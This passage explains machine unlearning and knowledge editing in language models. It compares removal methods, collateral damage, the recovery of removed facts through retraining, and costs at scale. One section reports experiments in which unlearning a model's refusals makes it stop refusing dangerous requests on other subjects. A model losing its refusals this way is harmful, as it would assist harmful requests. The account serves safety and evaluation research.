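| 128 answers per question, 1B model | RULE, 4.1% | Gradient ascent + retain training, 83.5% | 62.2% |
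| Reading the probabilities, postcodes | NPO | Gradient ascent + KL, about 97% | Close to chance |

Gradient ascent with retain training ranked first in one test and last in another, although both used TOFU's 20-author forget set and models of about the same size. The tests used different judges, but the two groups probably also ran the method at different strengths. So a company that names only its method has said little about how well the removal will hold. It would also need to report the settings, the tests and the remaining utility.

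RULE has the best result with a proper control against strangers who can only read a model's text, though it was tested only on invented authors and a small model. NPO did best against someone reading the probabilities. Neither result covers retraining, which restored most of the removed knowledge in the experiments by Deeb and Roger and in *Beyond Forgetting*. For a model whose weights are public, it is safer to assume that an approximate method has only hidden Anna's address, unless tests on that model show otherwise. Filtering the address out before training gives better protection, but it can't help a model that has already been trained. All of these tests depend on the company giving the tester the same model it gives the public.

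## What else does the model lose?

The settings that make removed facts hardest to recover often do the most harm to the rest of the model, as Hu and colleagues found with personal details. The model can lose facts related to the removed one, or general abilities such as reasoning or writing coherent sentences. Its behavior can also change, so that it invents answers, refuses harmless questions or stops refusing dangerous ones.

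Removing a fact thoroughly also requires removing some nearby facts, as in the family example of deep unlearning. Other nearby facts may be lost only because of how the model learned them. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two researchers whose names often appear together in the training text. A removal method can suppress the model's knowledge of both, even if their work has nothing in common.

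### One novel, three requests

Suppose a model stores the facts that Clara Voss wrote a novel called "The Salt Harbour", that the novel is about a lighthouse keeper, that it won the Lantern Prize, and that Voss comes from Eastford. The company agrees to remove the fact that Voss wrote the novel. Whether the other three facts should stay in the model depends on why someone asked for the removal.

| Reason for the request | Plot | Voss's birthplace | Prize |
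|---|---|---|---|
| Voss used a pen name and wants nobody to connect her with the novel | Keep | Keep, but stop giving it as the birthplace of the novel's author | Keep for the novel, remove for Voss |
| The real author is Jonas Berg, from Westford | Keep | Keep, but give Westford as the birthplace of the novel's author | Keep for the novel, move from Voss to Berg |
| Voss wants the model to forget her entirely | Keep | Remove | Keep for the novel, remove for Voss |

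Whether a loss counts as damage depends on the request. If the model forgets where Voss was born, that is damage under the first two requests but success under the third. Xu and colleagues propose that each request specify what the model must keep as well as what it must lose. They also score utility separately from specificity, which measures how little unrelated information has changed. Rinberg and colleagues decline to define a good result, because a loss that spreads far from the target may be excessive in one application and acceptable in another. Most benchmarks decide in advance what counts as damage by fixing a forget set and a retain set.

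### Facts that follow from an edit

Correcting the author's name is a case of knowledge editing, and the edit is only useful if the model's answers about facts that depend on it also change. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called these changes ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, and built a benchmark of 5,000 edits, RippleEdits, to test them. One edit gives the singer Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then name Prince as Carminowe's sibling and list Carminowe among the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. It should still correctly name Prince's mother and his sister Tyka Nelson. Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods, which did poorly on most of these checks. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

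Later methods still have trouble with implied facts. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for three methods on 100 single edits about well-known subjects. The edited models got only 19% to 26% of the logical consequences right. They correctly answered none of the questions that identify the subject indirectly, as the record-label question does. Two of the methods preserved all the other correct answers to the edited question, such as Tyka Nelson, while the older method MEMIT preserved 7%.

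*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for GPT-J averaged over five methods. The edited model gave the new answer for 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but it also lost 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. The first figure looks much better than the results in *SUIT*, probably in part because the main comparison gave every method the implied facts as extra edits, so the model did not have to infer them.

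They also found that edits disrupted more of the facts that should stay when those facts had similar internal representations. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that facts with similar representations are hard to change separately. Their method plans the changes to a whole group of related facts together, and skips an edit if the plan looks likely to fail. In a test of 839 edits on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it scored 72.4 for preserving other facts about the edited subject, compared with 58.7 for the next best method and 36.1 for ROME, but it skipped about 4% of the edits.

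### How far the loss spreads

Unlearning has ripple effects too, and they can reach facts with no logical link to the target. Rinberg and colleagues define the effect as a curve. If $U(\theta, c)$ is the accuracy of model $\theta$ on questions about a concept $c$, and $d$ is a measure of distance between concepts, the ripple effect of removing a target $t$ is

$$\mathcal{R}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\,c\,:\,d(t,c)=x}\big[U(\theta, c) - U(\theta', c)\big],$$

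where $\theta'$ is the model after removal. In words, it is the average loss of accuracy at distance $x$ from the target.

To measure it, they took 584 topics from the biology questions in WMDP and found the Wikipedia articles most similar to each. A language model then wrote 352,961 questions from those articles. They tested Llama3-8B-Instruct after each of eight unlearning methods. With every method, accuracy fell most near the target, and with nearly all of them it recovered further away. One method, ELM, showed a smooth recovery. TAR, a method meant to resist retraining, and gradient ascent with retain training both caused steep losses at every distance. ELM's curve was almost the same on four families of models, which suggests the pattern depends more on the method than on the model.

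Earlier tests of the same eight methods used MMLU, the general exam, and found very little loss. Rinberg and colleagues also found that accuracy fell much less on questions close to the WMDP ones than on the WMDP questions themselves. A method can therefore leave dangerous knowledge closely related to its target in place while damaging harmless knowledge that is less closely related. Some of the difference in accuracy loss may come from the questions, since a language model wrote the new ones and they may be easier.

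### Facts that several documents share

*DUSK* measures what happens to facts that appear both in the removed document and in others. It uses 120 invented professors and five documents written in different styles, such as an interview and a timeline. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents. Each document also covers 12 professors who appear nowhere else. The experiment trained Llama-3-8B on all five documents and then used various methods to unlearn one of them. These are some of the scores, on a scale from 0 to 100:

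| Model | Facts only in the removed document | Facts in all five | Facts only in the kept documents | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Reference | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| NPO + retain training | 27.1 | 54.4 | 51.1 | 37.8 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
| Task vectors | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |

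With all nine methods and variants, the model scored 25% to 66% below the reference model on shared facts, but only 1% to 12% below it on general ability. All but RMU harmed shared facts proportionally more than facts found only in the kept documents, even though four of the five documents still supported the shared facts.

The size of these losses depends partly on the experiment's design. Training continued until the score for facts found only in the kept documents fell below 70, so every method was bound to do some damage. The comparison between columns is more informative. It shows that the methods mainly damaged knowledge related to the removed document and barely lowered scores on a general exam.

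### Gaps that standard exams miss

An average score can hide a large loss if few of the questions concern the affected subject. Suppose an exam has 10,000 questions with four options each, and 100 of them are about virology. If a model's accuracy on those 100 falls from 60% to 25%, the rate expected from guessing, its overall score falls by only 0.35 percentage points.

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for losses of this kind in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*. They define a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, although the forget set does not contain the answer. They searched for holes with two types of question. For "adjacent" questions, a language model wrote harmless questions about keywords from the forget set. If the forget set contained instructions for mixing a bomb, an adjacent question might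 be about mixing ingredients in a kitchen. For "latent" questions, they trained another model by trial and error to find harmless questions that made the unlearned model fail.

They used models with 7 billion parameters. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 10. The failures below are answers that scored 1, and most of them were incomplete or gibberish.

| Method | Adjacent questions failed | Latent questions failed | MMLU before and after |
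|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent + KL | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5 → 51.6 |
| Gradient ascent + random answers + retain training | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5 → 51.2 |
| NPO + retain training | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5 → 53.6 |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5 → 57.4 |

The original models failed none of the adjacent questions and at most 1% of the latent ones. The latent figures don't show how often an ordinary user would see a failure, because Ko and colleagues kept only questions that had already produced the worst answers. The adjacent figures are fairer, since the question writer had no feedback from the unlearned models. They are still alarming for RMU, even though it lowered the model's MMLU score by only about one point. After RMU, the model couldn't give a coherent answer to a general question about how virology relates to other sciences.

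Multiple-choice exams can miss some of the damage, because a model can pick the right letter even if it can no longer write a sensible paragraph. MT-Bench, which scores written answers from 1 to 10, showed some of it. The score fell from 6.7 to 5.1 for the method that used random answers, but only from 7.3 to 7.0 for RMU.

Repairing the holes was difficult. Ko and colleagues took the model unlearned with random answers and trained it on the questions it had failed. With ordinary training, it no longer failed any adjacent questions, but it gave harmful answers to 10% of the requests it was meant to have unlearned. With a KL loss, it did so for 90%. In both cases, a new search found new holes. The researchers then added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the start. Over three rounds, the model's failure rate on adjacent questions fell from 38.5% to 8.1%,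 rose to 65.2%, then fell to 27.6%.

The same problem exists in models that take images. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the definition to harmless pictures paired with questions and notes that holes can also come from the way a model combines the picture with the question.

Searching for holes takes many queries, so it would help to know which subjects to search. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, try to predict those subjects from the models' internal activity. Their tool runs the original and unlearned models on the same general text and breaks down their activity at one layer into about 100,000 features. It then finds the features that are weaker in the unlearned model, and a language model describes each one and assigns it to a subject. The tool needs both models' weights but not the data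 used for removal.

After RMU had removed hazardous knowledge from three models, MNEME's predictions of which MMLU subjects the models had become worse at were 92% to 98% accurate, compared with 47% for random guesses. Since the predictions were checked against MMLU scores, this doesn't show that MNEME can find losses that MMLU misses. The evidence would be more convincing if MNEME's predictions led testers to losses like those that Ko and colleagues found.

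### Invented answers and lost refusals

A model that has unlearned who wrote "The Salt Harbour" still has to produce some response when asked. If it guesses, as the reference model might, it may credit the novel to another writer. That answer counts as successful unlearning, but it is also a new false statement about a real person.

Training the model to say "I don't know" avoids the false statement, but the refusals can spread to other questions, as Zhang and colleagues found with common-sense questions. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried this on TOFU with ten authors to forget. With either of the usual retain losses, the model's utility fell from about 76 to 0. The model may not have lost everything, because the utility score is 0 if any one of its parts is 0. With a different retain loss, the same kind of training left utility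 at 75, so the spread of refusals is avoidable, at least on this test.

Removal can also make a model refuse too little. In earlier work, other researchers had trained a model to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, asked whether unlearning could have a similar effect. They collected a model's refusals of dangerous requests on one subject and used NPO to make those refusals less probable. These are the percentages of requests that Mistral-7B refused when the subject was general safety:

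| Test | Before | After removal | After removal with retain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 |

The retain data, which mixed examples of refusals on the other subjects with ordinary requests, fully restored refusals on cybersecurity but only partly restored those on bias and privacy. Removing refusals on cybersecurity had a narrower effect, reducing refusals on safety from 94% to 64% and hardly changing those on bias. These losses matched the overlap between the model's internal representations of the subjects before removal. The representation of safety overlapped with those of all the other subjects, while that of cybersecurity overlapped mainly with safety.

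The model's MMLU score fell by only about one point, partly because Mushtaq and colleagues chose a version of the model whose score on five MMLU subjects had fallen by less than 3%. More importantly, they removed refusals rather than facts, so the experiment doesn't show that removing an address or an author's name makes a model misbehave. Because the experiment shows that NPO can change a model's behavior well beyond the examples it trains on, a company should still test refusals before and after any removal.

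### The trade-off between forgetting and utility

Each removal method has settings that make it stronger or weaker. Plotting how much the model forgets against how much utility it keeps at each setting gives a curve. One method is better than another only if it keeps more utility at the same level of forgetting. In the *DUSK* results, NPO without retain training keeps many more of the shared facts, but it also leaves many more of the facts that should be removed, so the two results could lie on the same curve.

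The shape of the curve depends on how similar the forget and retain texts are to the model. Let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the ordinary prediction loss on the two texts. Gradient ascent moves the weights along $g_f$. If $g_r$ points in nearly the same direction, the step also makes the model worse at the retain text. Ren and colleagues describe a method by Bu and colleagues that tries to avoid this by moving the weights against

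$$g = \frac{g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert} - \frac{g_f}{\lVert g_f\rVert}.$$

If $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients, then

$$g \cdot g_r = \lVert g_r\rVert\,(1-\cos\varphi), \qquad g \cdot g_f = -\lVert g_f\rVert\,(1-\cos\varphi).$$

A small enough step therefore improves the model on the retain text and makes it worse on the forget text, unless the gradients point in exactly the same direction. The factor $1-\cos\varphi$ is 1 when the gradients are at right angles, but only 0.015 when they are 10 degrees apart. Each step then achieves very little, so the method can't easily separate two facts that the model treats almost alike.

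Ko and colleagues' results show that a retain set can protect only a narrow range of knowledge. Three of their methods used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, as the retain set. Scores on TruthfulQA rose with all three, but answers to adjacent questions got much worse. A retain set for Voss's request should therefore include her other books, other winners of the Lantern Prize and other novels about lighthouses.

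Researchers report much smaller losses with some recent methods. Zare Zade and colleagues work on attention, the part of a model that controls how much each token draws on earlier ones. They divide the attention scores in a copy of the model by a number greater than 1, which spreads attention more evenly. This makes names, dates and other factual words much less probable, but has less effect on words like "is" and "the". They then train the original model to imitate the copy on the forget set, with a retain loss for everything else.

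On TOFU, with Llama-2-7B-chat and 20 authors to forget, the new method reduced utility only from 75.9 to 73.8, while NPO with retain training reduced it to 56.6. The new method also scored slightly higher on forgetting (78.7 against 73.0). Wu and Zhou report gains for their token-level method on TOFU and WMDP, with Phi-1.5, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-3-8B.

These are real improvements on those tests, but collateral damage is easy to avoid on TOFU. Its fictional authors were invented separately, so facts about one rarely imply facts about another. Many of its utility questions are about the retained authors, whom the retain loss directly protects. Good scores on TOFU don't show that a model would still know the plot of "The Salt Harbour" after forgetting who wrote it. To find out, the company would have to ask the model about the novel, its author and its prize before and after the removal.

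## What does removal cost as the amount to remove grows?

Checking what a model still knows about one novel takes a handful of questions, but a company with ten thousand removal requests has to run such a check for each one. It also has to compute the change to the model, find everything in the training text that carries the facts, and store the data and earlier versions of the model that its method needs. Published comparisons mostly report the work of computing the change, which for approximate methods is probably the smallest of these four tasks.

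### Four costs

Training computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of training tokens. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. MUSE's smaller news forget set has 0.8 million tokens. One pass over those articles and an equal amount of retain text covers 1.6 million tokens, so retraining one of the *Deep Ignorance* models from scratch would take about 340,000 times as much computation as that pass. A developer who made ten passes with each of 27 settings, the number Dorna and colleagues tried for each method, would still use less than a thousandth of the computation needed for retraining.

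The effort of finding a fact in the training text is harder to estimate because, as Xu and colleagues point out, the fact may come from records nobody has identified. A computer can search the text for ten thousand names in one scan, but a person or program then has to judge which results are about the right Anna Keller. Knowledge editing avoids this search because it starts from a statement of the fact rather than from documents.

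The amount of testing grows with the number of facts and the number of ways someone might ask about them. *REBEL* tries up to 4,220 versions of each question to find ones that reveal the removed fact, so testing ten thousand facts with one question each could mean generating and judging about 42 million answers. A relearning test requires further training, and O'Brien and colleagues report that theirs took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips with a model that is small by current standards. The reference model requires the most computation. For a fact learned in ordinary pretraining, the proper comparison is a model retrained without it, and approximate methods are meant to avoid that retraining.

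Storage matters most for methods that go back to an earlier state of the model. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of a model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. One copy of it would take 5.6 terabytes. Any method that retrains also needs the original training text, which the model's developer may have reasons to delete.

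Few published tests of removal go beyond models of about 8 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is 350 times as large, so how removal works at that size is mostly guesswork. Wang and colleagues did test models with 27 and 31 billion parameters, but their results got worse between 50 and 200 targets. In MUSE, too, models lost more of the knowledge they were meant to keep as the forget set grew. The damage from an update can therefore keep rising with the amount removed, even if the update still takes little compute.

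### Splitting the training data into shards

SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) reduces the computation needed for exact unlearning by dividing the training data at random into shards and training a separate model on each. To answer a question, the system runs all the models and combines their outputs, for example by a vote. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, because the other models were not trained on it.

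With 20 shards of equal size, removing one document means retraining 5% of the system. For $k$ documents scattered at random over $S$ shards, the expected share is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^{k}.$$

| Documents to remove | Share of a 20-shard system to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

The table's figures are for requests that the developer collects and handles together. If the developer instead handles each request separately, at 5% of the cost of training the whole system, 20 requests cost as much as training it once, and 100 cost as much as training it five times. Batching saves money, but Anna has to wait until the batch is full.

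Developers can reduce retraining further by dividing each shard into, say, ten slices, training the shard's model on them in order, and saving a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) after each one. If the document was in the seventh slice, retraining can start from the checkpoint saved after the sixth. With a single pass through the data, this means repeating 55% of the shard's training on average, or 2.75% of the whole system's. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate, because retraining must start from the earliest affected slice in each shard.

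These figures are based on the number of documents removed, but Anna's complaint is about a fact, which can appear in several documents. If five pages give her address, her single request affects 23% of the system on average. A well-known fact that appears in a thousand passages is almost certain to be in every shard.

If a developer used a thousand shards, removing 100 documents would affect only about 10% of the system, but each model would learn from only a thousandth of the text. This is the main reason SISA has not suited large language models, which get much of their ability from training on a huge amount of text together. Even with 20 shards, each model would train on only 27.5 billion of the 550 billion tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. By a common rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of 1.4 billion parameters. Such a model would also recall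 fewer facts, because recall depends heavily on how often a fact appears in the training text.

Answering questions would also take more computation, because all 20 models would have to run for every token. Voting works well when the models choose among four news topics, but it is awkward for writing a paragraph. Ten slices in each of 20 shards also mean 200 checkpoints, which would take up 2.8 terabytes for models with 7 billion parameters and over a thousand terabytes for models the size of Kimi K3. *Machine Unlearning* (2026), a review of the field, lists the drawbacks of sharding as constraints on the model's structure, more complicated training and extra storage. Its benchmark uses DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters that sorts news headlines by topic, partly because the experiment requires many rounds of retraining.

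### Editing ten thousand facts at once

Knowledge editing does much less damage per fact. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* tested MEMIT by inserting up to 10,000 false statements at a time. The table shows the results for GPT-J after 10,000 edits. The first two columns of percentages show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, and the third shows how often it still gave the true answer the higher probability for neighbouring subjects.

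| Method | New answer preferred | Same, rephrased prompt | Neighbouring subjects still right | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% | – |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% | about 29 minutes |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 12.3 hours |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% | 7.4 hours |

ROME's scores are at chance level, which suggests that the edits had broken the model. ROME worked well up to about 10 edits and had begun to degrade by 32. Fine-tuning taught the new facts, but the model then wrote badly repetitive text. MEMIT left the model's writing almost as varied as before and took 2.7 seconds per fact. Most of that time went into finding the value vector for each fact, one after another, but a developer could run those searches in parallel.

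The score for neighbouring subjects falls by about ten percentage points. The drop was no smaller on GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, where the score fell from 81.6% to 70.8%. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* also reports a second test on GPT-J, which used 10,000 true facts and a stricter measure that counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the most probable of all. MEMIT succeeded for 96.7% of the facts, and accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. This is weak evidence that editing does little harm to other facts, because the model got nearly three quarters of the unrelated questions wrong before it was edited.

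*Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) found that, on Llama-3, a single large batch can harm the model more than the same number of edits split into several smaller batches. But damage also builds up over successive edits, as *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* showed with 2,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J.

A company could use MEMIT to overwrite ten thousand home addresses with "unknown" overnight. But the MEMIT experiments measured whether the new answer became more likely than the old one, and did not test whether someone could still recover the old one. Batch editing therefore looks reasonable for outdated facts, if the developer can accept some loss of utility, but not for private ones such as Anna's address.

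### Filtering the training text

Keeping a fact out of a model's training data takes less work than removing it after training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach on knowledge related to biological weapons. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject, then searched the training text for documents containing at least two of those terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two and needed no further checking. In the two-stage version of the filter, a small classifier selects which of the remaining documents to remove.

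Filtering used less than 1% of the computation that training did. It occupied 80 Nvidia H100 chips for about a day and a half, and its share of machine time was probably larger than its share of computation, because much of the work was plain text search. The computation needed also depends little on the length of the search list. Adding ten thousand names would hardly slow the first stage, though it would send more documents to the second.

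The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, and they resisted relearning far better than models treated with any approximate method. O'Brien and colleagues trained them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject without restoring the knowledge to the unfiltered model's level. Methods applied after training typically fail within a few hundred steps of such retraining. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles the model's internal representations of unwanted text.

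These measurements call for some caution, because the unfiltered model answered only about half of the original WMDP biology questions correctly, and always choosing the longest answer would score 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions whose answers other models could guess without reading the question, and also tested the models without showing them the answer options. The results held up on these harder tests, except that an attack on the models' internal activity raised their multiple-choice scores.

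Filters also miss some documents they should remove and flag others they should keep. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, cite a precision of 44% at a recall of 98% for the classifier in *Deep Ignorance*, so it catches nearly all the hazardous documents, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. A developer can accept that when the subject is a small part of biology, but an equally imprecise filter for home addresses would remove a lot of local news.

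Filtering the training data can't remove facts from a model that already exists, so it is cheaper than retraining only if the company was going to train a new model anyway.

### When an ability comes back by another route

Filtering works less well on skills than on facts. In October 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the company's own test of how well the model exploits real software flaws. A version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released version and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3.

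The new model improved on K3 by 57 percentage points with the cyberattack material and by 48 points without it, so about five sixths of the improvement didn't depend on that material. Maier explains that Moonshot kept the general coding tasks and removed security-related data only from mid-training (a late stage that uses selected text) and from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so it still had whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining.

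A model that gets better at reading code, finding errors and running programs will also get better at exploiting errors. The filter may also have missed some material, and the two explanations can't be told apart from the published figures. Either way, a developer that wants to remove an ability has to measure it afterwards, because the amount of data removed is a poor guide to how much of the ability remains. Anna's case is easier in this respect, because a model can't learn where she lived by practicing coding.

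### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering also requires a separate training run for each version of a model when different users should get different versions. A hospital, for example, may need a model with knowledge of virology that the public version should not have. Several groups have instead trained one model in which knowledge of a chosen subject collects in weights that the developer can later switch off.

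*Gradient Routing* (2024) trained a model of 0.7 billion parameters so that 20 tokens related to virology updated only a small reserved part of the model, then deleted that part. Even after retraining on virology text, the model's prediction loss on hazardous biology was 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 higher on ordinary web text.

Shilov and colleagues refined the method and called their version selective gradient masking. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as belonging to that subject updates only the reserved weights. When the model trains on text labelled as unrelated, the reserved weights are temporarily set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets them to zero permanently.

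The method's main advantage is that it tolerates missing labels. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject tends to update them more than the rest of the model. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a small model on English and Spanish stories and then removing Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about one million Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the information had leaked into the other weights. A filter that missed the same text would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data. The leak got smaller as the models got larger, although the largest in that test had only 64 million parameters.

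For a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. The method made training on general knowledge 5% or 6% less efficient (the paper gives both figures). They then retrained the model on biology until it matched one that had never lost the knowledge. This took 92 million tokens, the same number as for a model trained on strictly filtered text. A model that had its biology knowledge removed with RMU needed only 13 million. A model trained with a looser filter, which removed only articles labelled as biology, needed 85 million. The small lead over the looser filter may not show more thorough removal, because the masked model was slightly worse at everything, and a weaker model takes longer to learn.

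Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built a larger version of the idea, called GRAM, in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. GRAM adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp, which stands in for a company's private code. Text about virology always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. The operator can switch each module on or off, so four modules give 16 possible versions from one training run. Filtering would take five runs to produce the five versions they compared.

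Roland and colleagues measured the knowledge left after removal with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. The ratio never gets close to zero, because a model can predict much of a virology paper just by knowing English. When they labelled only half of the training data, GRAM's average ratio for the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. With complete labels, the two methods performed about equally well on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

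The relearning test was much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, using about 0.5 million tokens, roughly 1/600 as many. Roland and colleagues say that it represents an attacker with limited means, and that they don't know how later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, would affect the separation. The Kimi result is a reason to take that uncertainty seriously.

Neither experiment would help much someone who wants one address removed. GRAM worked with up to 20 subjects in a test on children's stories, and nobody could build a module for each of ten thousand people. But a developer could route all home addresses into one module and switch it off for the public. This would remove everyone's address at once, along with the addresses of town halls, and the developer would have to choose this approach before training.

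### Distilling an unlearned model

A developer can copy a finished model's good behaviour into new weights, even though it is too late to reserve weights in the original. Distillation does this by training one model, the student, to reproduce the next-token probabilities of another, the teacher. Companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that helps explain why removed facts return. The researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and a reference model of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference model until their outputs were almost identical. Judged by its answers, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean perfectly. But when the researchers retrained both models on Korean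 text, it learned the language much faster than the reference model did. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same reference model, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. The bilingual model had therefore kept traces of Korean that didn't show in its answers.

This suggests a method for models that have no reference model. The developer first suppresses the unwanted knowledge with an ordinary approximate method, then distils the result into a student with random weights. The teacher's outputs no longer contain the knowledge, so the student isn't trained on it. In tests on language and arithmetic, this made relearning much slower with all three unlearning methods tested, and sometimes nearly as slow as after perfect filtering. It worked less well when the teacher was poor. After RMU on arithmetic, the teacher correctly solved only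 62% of the problems it was meant to remain able to solve, compared with 80% for the best method.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model instead of replacing it. The student starts from

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength and $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage. With $\alpha = 0$ the student is the suppressed model itself, and with $\alpha = 1$ nothing of it remains. Distillation then repairs the damage. A larger $\alpha$ makes the removal harder to reverse and the repair more expensive. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation. The developer had to label only 0.01% of the training data, which makes the finding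 cheaper as well.

That is still far too much for one request. But a single distillation can cover any number of removals, and a company that distils its models anyway needs extra compute only for the unlearning step beforehand.

| Approach | Largest model tested | Computation | Resistance to relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion parameters | Under 1% on top of training | Held for 305 million tokens |
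| Reserved weights (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | 5–6% on top of training | 92 million tokens to recover, against 13 million after RMU |
| Modules (Roland and colleagues) | 5 billion | One run in place of five | Close to filtering after 0.5 million tokens |
| Damage and distillation (Lee, Foote and colleagues) | 100 million (language test) | 60–80% of retraining | Matched filtered retraining |

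The token counts in the last column come from different subjects, model sizes and definitions of recovery, so they can't be used to rank the four approaches. In all four, the final weights either never learned the knowledge or no longer include the part that did. All four were tested on broad subjects or skills, and it is not yet known how well they would work on thousands of unrelated personal facts.

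### Keeping facts outside the weights

Filtering can't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested its filtered models on 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Anyone who has such a document can therefore get the model's help with it.

A company can make use of the same weakness by keeping certain facts in a database and having the system look them up and add them to the prompt when a user needs them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this for companies that keep their weights private, so that only trusted users can reach a database of dangerous knowledge. To handle addresses this way, the company would filter them out of the training text and keep the ones it may lawfully show in a directory. Removing Anna's address then means deleting one record, which doesn't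 affect the other addresses. The work is the same whatever the size of the model and grows in proportion to the number of deletions.

This design makes removal less work but adds a little computation to every question, because the system has to search the database and the model has to read a longer prompt. The company also has to delete any copies in indexes and caches. More importantly, the design works only if the weights don't already contain the fact, so the filter must have removed Anna's address from the data before training.

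Ren and colleagues describe systems that use an external store in the opposite way, to hold the facts to be forgotten. When a question matches one of these facts, the system adds an instruction to keep it confidential. Each new request adds only one entry, which is about as little work as removal can take. But the address stays in the weights, and the company has to keep a copy of it, as with an output filter.

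## Does a removal last through later requests and updates?

Updates to a model's weights aren't independent of one another, unlike deletions from a directory. If the company removes Anna's address in January and the link between Clara Voss and her novel in March, the March update changes a model that the January update has already changed.

The company can't wait until it has every request, because new ones keep arriving. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, also normally gives it one month to respond to an erasure request. *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) assumes that companies will collect requests and process them in periodic rounds. A model in use for two years would still go through 24 monthly rounds.

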